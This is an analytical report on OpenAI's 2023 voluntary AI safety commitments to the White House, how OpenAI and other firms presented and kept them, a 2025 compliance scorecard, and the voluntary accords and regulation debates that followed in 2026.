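The New York Times wrote that, according to experts, the companies' existing practices already reflected the commitments. It called the commitments largely "the lowest common denominator" in a story reprinted as the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *7 tech firms agree to AI safeguards after pressure from White House*. An official had defended the commitments on a call with reporters the day before, saying that some companies, including OpenAI, already used red teams and that the aim was to get all of them to do so while also "pushing the envelope", according to Roll Call's *Companies have pledged safe AI development, White House says* (2023). FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments* reports that an official on the call said some of the commitments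 would change the status quo, but it gives no example. The Times's description fits OpenAI, given the practices Altman had described to the Senate in May.

Others objected that promises were no substitute for law. Paul Barrett, of New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, said it was vital for Congress to legislate promptly because nobody could enforce the commitments. Scharre called them a valuable first step that "must lead towards future binding regulations". The White House also wanted binding rules, but defended the commitments as a way to act quickly. Reed said "you can't sleep on this technology", and officials later told Politico that the pledges were what was possible in a month. Brandie Nonnecke, a technology policy researcher at Berkeley, wrote in *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* (2023) that a law forcing AI companies to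 open their data and models to outsiders might violate the First Amendment's protection of speech. She cited a court's decision to strike down a Maryland law that made online platforms disclose information about political advertisements. Companies that volunteered the same access would avoid years of litigation.

Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objected to the closed-door process. She told the Associated Press that a wider public debate would raise issues on which companies "almost certainly won't voluntarily commit" because those issues affect their business models. The text does not cover jobs, market competition, the environmental impact of building models or the use of copyrighted work to train them, which supports her point.

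On enforcement, Zients told NPR that the administration would "use every lever that we have in the federal government" but also needed legislation (Michigan Public, *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI*). He told Bloomberg that the companies "can't grade their own homework", but the text lets them choose their own examiners. Nonnecke identified the most plausible means of enforcement, the Federal Trade Commission's power to punish deceptive practices, and argued that the companies' tests and reports would give the commission evidence. That power works best against a definite promise. The commission would have had a straightforward case if OpenAI had pledged to test every new model and then skipped one, but the company pledged to test "major" releases of models beyond a frontier that it could define for itself.

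## How did OpenAI present its part, and did its account hold up?

OpenAI wrote only three paragraphs about the commitments on the day it made them, about 160 words in total. The rest of its post is the full text that the White House had released.

In those paragraphs, OpenAI said the process was "coordinated by the White House" and called it an important step towards effective AI governance in the United States and abroad. It promised to "continue to pilot and refine concrete governance practices" for highly capable models "like the ones that we produce", and to keep investing in research that could inform regulation, such as ways of assessing dangerous capabilities. The last paragraph quotes Anna Makanju, who said that policymakers were considering new laws for such systems and that the commitments contributed "specific and concrete practices" to the discussion. She described the announcement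 as part of OpenAI's "ongoing collaboration" with governments, civil society and others.

OpenAI claimed that it was helping lawmakers, improving its own practices and working with governments. It presented the commitments as more of what it was already doing, using the words "continue" and "ongoing" twice each in the three paragraphs. That account was modest and probably accurate, but the promise to continue is hard to test because a company can keep it without changing anything.

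OpenAI gave no dates, did not explain how it would carry out any of the eight commitments and named nobody outside the company who would check that it did. It did not repeat the call for licences that Altman had made to the Senate two months earlier. Under the shared text, individual companies "may make additional commitments", but OpenAI's post adds none.

The lack of deadlines and outside checks in OpenAI's post is easy to excuse, since the shared text has none either and companies rarely publish compliance plans on the day of a presidential announcement. The phrase "like the ones that we produce" is more of a problem, because a casual reader could take it to mean that the commitments covered GPT-4. The scope clause, which OpenAI reprinted without comment, exempted every model the company was then selling from the five most definite commitments.

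### What the other companies published

Microsoft did add pledges of its own. A document dated two days before the announcement lists fourteen (Microsoft, 2023), a few of which overlap with the shared text, such as red-teaming and labelling AI-generated images. Others add new duties. Microsoft would follow NIST's risk framework and attest to this in customer contracts, publish a transparency report every year, and write a safety plan before training any highly capable model. Three more require little of Microsoft because they only express support for policies, namely a licensing regime, a national registry of high-risk AI systems, and rules requiring AI providers to know their customers.

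Under another item in the document, Microsoft, Alphabet, Anthropic and OpenAI, the four companies from the May meeting, would each work with the White House to find or set up a forum to recommend safety standards. The standards were to be "clear, definite, and capable of being evaluated independently by third parties", and the four would update the White House on progress at the end of 2023. This is more definite than anything about standards in the shared text, and it has a date. OpenAI's post doesn't mention it. Because the update was for the White House and not the public, outsiders might not know whether OpenAI kept this promise.

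Microsoft also relied on OpenAI's work to meet its own commitments. For the OpenAI models it sold through its cloud service, Microsoft promised to refer customers to OpenAI's red-teaming results and to use OpenAI's safety reports.

The other companies' statements were closer to OpenAI's. Google's *Our commitment to advancing bold and responsible AI, together* mostly lists existing work, though Google also said it would soon build watermarking into its latest models. Amazon repeated the eight commitments and called them "aligned with" its existing approach. It was more open than OpenAI about their scope, explaining near the top that they concerned future models more powerful than any yet released. In a statement to FedScoop, Meta's Nick Clegg called the commitments an important first step and a model for other governments.

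Inflection AI's *The precautionary principle* (2023) is the bluntest of the statements. The company called the announcement "a small but positive first step", hoped for comprehensive regulation and wanted a legal ban on chatbots in electioneering. It also said it "will share" key findings about dangerous capabilities with companies and governments, while the joint commitments only require companies to "work toward" doing so.

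Anthropic appears not to have published its own statement that day. Four days later, Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) gave the kind of detail that OpenAI left out of its post. It recommended that no single employee have standing access to critical AI systems, so that anyone who needed access would have to ask a colleague. Anthropic was still putting this into practice itself. It added that such measures could begin voluntarily but that governments might eventually require them.

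The companies also described the White House's role differently. OpenAI wrote that the White House had "coordinated" the process, and Clegg called it "White House-led". Microsoft wrote in *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI* (2023) that the administration had "crafted" the commitments. Amazon wrote that the White House had met the companies "to identify" the commitments. The companies may have chosen these words out of courtesy, but OpenAI's wording gives the government less credit for writing the commitments than Microsoft's does.

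### Did the commitments help lawmakers?

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, said on the day of the announcement that he would work with the administration and both parties to build on the pledges, according to PBS. Ee and O'Brien wrote that it remained to be seen whether the commitments would become a basis for regulation or an obstacle to it.

Biden's executive order of October 2023 built on the commitments by turning a loose promise to share information with governments into a duty to hand over safety test results. This is the best evidence for Makanju's claim, but the requirement lasted less than fifteen months before Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* notes that nobody undid the commitments when the order ended. They were the companies' own promises, so Trump could not have revoked them in the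 same way.

Altman said in September 2026 that he had expected Congress to create a "basic framework" after his 2023 testimony, but it had not, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*. He thought this was because the technology moved so fast that people struggled to regulate the right things without slowing innovation.

State legislatures did more, and California's 2025 frontier AI law imposes duties that resemble some of the seven companies' promises. The commitments may have influenced the law, or its drafters may have drawn on the same ideas about testing and disclosure that were circulating before July 2023.

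By then OpenAI itself was arguing that promises were no longer enough. On 9 September, Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that AI systems that speed up AI research demand "more than voluntary commitments" (Lehane, 2026). He called for mandatory national rules, including common testing requirements and independent assessment, and conceded that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing the most serious risks.

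Less than three weeks later, on 29 September, OpenAI made another set of voluntary commitments at the White House. President Trump and six companies signed an accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Greg Brockman attended for OpenAI, as he had in July 2023, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

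The new accord goes further than the 2023 text, at least in covering audits. Altman had asked the Senate to require independent audits more than three years earlier.

### What OpenAI did next

OpenAI met the commitment to set up or join a body for common standards by helping to found the Frontier Model Forum that July. That autumn the forum's four founders and several philanthropists put more than $10 million into a fund for outside safety research. In an update OpenAI published, the forum called the fund an important part of fulfilling the commitment on third-party discovery of vulnerabilities. That is a generous reading because the companies had committed to bounties or prizes, not research grants, though grants serve the same aim.

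OpenAI gave a much fuller account of its progress on 26 October 2023, in *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk*. It was responding to Britain's technology secretary, who had asked the leading companies for their safety policies before a summit at Bletchley Park, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*.

The clearest case of compliance in that account is DALL-E 3, an image generator. OpenAI (2023) called it its first major public release of a new model since the commitments. Before release, internal and outside testers checked whether it could produce diagrams or visual instructions useful for making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They found minimal risk, partly because the model got such subjects wrong and partly because it refused requests. OpenAI also published a safety report, called a system card, before adding the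 model to ChatGPT. The scope clause named DALL-E 2 among other models, so OpenAI evidently accepted that the commitments covered its successor.

Other items were unfinished. OpenAI was still choosing between ways of marking AI-generated images and was internally testing a tool to recognise pictures made by DALL-E 3. That didn't breach the watermarking commitment, which has no deadline. OpenAI had also started a working group within the Frontier Model Forum on how laboratories could confidentially warn each other about dangerous capabilities, but no such system existed yet.

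Much of the rest was older than the commitments. The weapons, hacking and self-copying tests on GPT-4 took place before its release in March 2023. The bug bounty programme, with rewards from $200 to $20,000, was not new either, as Altman had told the Senate in May that OpenAI paid people who reported security flaws. But OpenAI described the programme directly after a working group it had started "since making the voluntary commitments", so a reader could easily think both were new.

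The more important new work was on what to do with test results. On the same day, OpenAI announced a Preparedness team, led by the computer scientist Aleksander Madry, to track catastrophic risks from its models. In a statement to the Senate, Madry called this work "one more way" of meeting the July commitments. The company published the team's Preparedness Framework that December, according to OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025).

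The July text requires companies to test and report but doesn't specify what they must do if a model fails. The framework was meant to fill that gap by linking levels of risk to safeguards and release decisions. OpenAI was still using it in September 2026, when Axios reported that a forthcoming model, Astra, was the first the company had placed at its "critical" level for cyber capability. OpenAI's rules required stronger safeguards for such a model during development as well as before release. This is good evidence that OpenAI kept refining its practices, as it had promised. However, the framework concentrates on catastrophic risks, while the July red-teaming commitment also covers bias and discrimination, which OpenAI left to its other safety work.

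OpenAI also had to apply its framework under deadline pressure. *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it 'failed' its first test*, published by The Washington Post in July 2024, cited people familiar with the matter. They said that members of the safety team had felt pressed to rush the new tests on GPT-4o so that it could launch in May, and that the company had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. A spokesperson replied that OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. A member of the Preparedness team told the newspaper that the testing was done in a single week and was sufficient, but that this was not the best way to do it.

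Even by its critics' account, OpenAI ran the tests. The commitments don't specify how long testing should take, so a hurried week probably satisfied the wording, but it is harder to reconcile with the "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed" testing regime that the companies had promised. OpenAI published GPT-4o's system card in August, almost three months after the model's launch, whereas it had published DALL-E 3's before launch.

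OpenAI's later progress reports moved away from the White House list. In May 2024 it made further commitments at a summit in Seoul, which it described as "aligning with steps we have already taken". It organised its February 2025 update around the commitments made at Bletchley and Seoul. Those overlap with the July 2023 commitments, but readers had to work out for themselves how OpenAI was doing on the original eight.

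### The 2025 scorecard

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, four researchers from Brown, Harvard and Stanford scored all 16 companies that had signed the commitments by the end of 2024. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the text's own words. A company earned a point only if its published documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers scored every item separately and agreed on about three quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole group settled the rest. The researchers attributed many of the disagreements to the vagueness of the commitments.

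OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, or 83.3%. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 76.7% and Microsoft 73.3%. The average was 53%, and Apple, which had joined a year after the others, came last with 13.3%. OpenAI earned full marks for red-teaming, information sharing, outside reporting of vulnerabilities and watermarking. It missed these five points:

- having a programme to detect insider threats
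- reporting the model's limitations
- reporting what the model is suitable for
- empowering its trust and safety teams
- helping citizens understand the technology, which no company achieved

The two missing points on public reporting are the most surprising, because OpenAI had offered its system cards as evidence of its openness. The missing insider-threat point may be weaker evidence of how OpenAI behaved. Altman had told the Senate that the company had insider-threat controls, so the researchers may have deducted the point because OpenAI hadn't documented them publicly.

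Across the industry, companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but the commitment ranks last either way. The figures differ because the text lists Palantir, a data-analysis company, among eleven companies scoring zero, while the detailed table gives it full marks. Companies also have the best excuse for silence on this commitment, since describing their defences in detail could help a thief.

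*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* measures what companies disclosed, so its scores can understate or overstate how well they kept their commitments. A company that protected its weights well but disclosed nothing about it scored zero, while a constructive step could earn a point even if the company contradicted it elsewhere. The researchers excluded press reports, so the complaints about GPT-4o could not affect OpenAI's score, although they concerned events within the period covered. The researchers also looked for evidence dating back to the beginning of 2023, more than six months before the commitments, so OpenAI may have received some credit for things it would have done anyway.

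The score therefore shows that OpenAI published more evidence of keeping its promises than any other company did, not that it kept 83% of them. The seven original companies averaged 69%, against 44.6% for the eight that joined in September 2023. The researchers suspected that the first group scored higher because its business practices already fitted the commitments better, as critics had said in July 2023.

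### OpenAI and two administrations

Makanju's remark about "ongoing collaboration" with governments was true when she made it. Besides the May meeting, OpenAI had, according to FedScoop, taken part in talks in April 2023 with Anne Neuberger, the White House's chief cyber adviser, who urged companies to consider watermarking.

OpenAI's collaboration with government later went further than the July text required. The company signed voluntary agreements with government AI institutes in the United States and Britain. The American agreement let officials examine its models directly, and in the 2025 scorecard, only OpenAI and Anthropic received credit for sharing information with the government in this way. OpenAI later wrote that its joint work with the two institutes had included attacking its safeguards against biological misuse and testing its products for security flaws.

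OpenAI's requests to governments changed more than its willingness to work with them. In March 2025, with Trump back in office, Lehane told Axios that "maybe the biggest risk here is actually missing out on the opportunity". OpenAI asked the White House to override state AI laws. It suggested that companies could volunteer their models for testing by a government institute and, in return, receive protection from liability under those state laws. These requests differed greatly from what Altman had proposed to the Senate in May 2023.

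By September 2026, Lehane was calling for mandatory federal rules and endorsing four California bills, some of which OpenAI had previously declined to support. He said the company had reconsidered after a recent jump in AI capabilities. That may well be true, since OpenAI had just built the first model to reach the company's own "critical" level. But its 2025 position had also suited a new administration that wanted fewer rules, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much of either change came from evidence and how much from politics.

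Altman told Axios that same month that the Trump administration had reviewed Astra before its release. He called the review a "productive process" and stressed that it was voluntary, adding, "But we of course did it." Under the administration's framework, officials may get access to some advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The 2023 commitments included no such review, but they were public, so critics could read them and point out the gaps. The White House does not plan to publish the 2026 framework, so outsiders cannot judge what officials looked for in Astra or what they could have done if they had found it.
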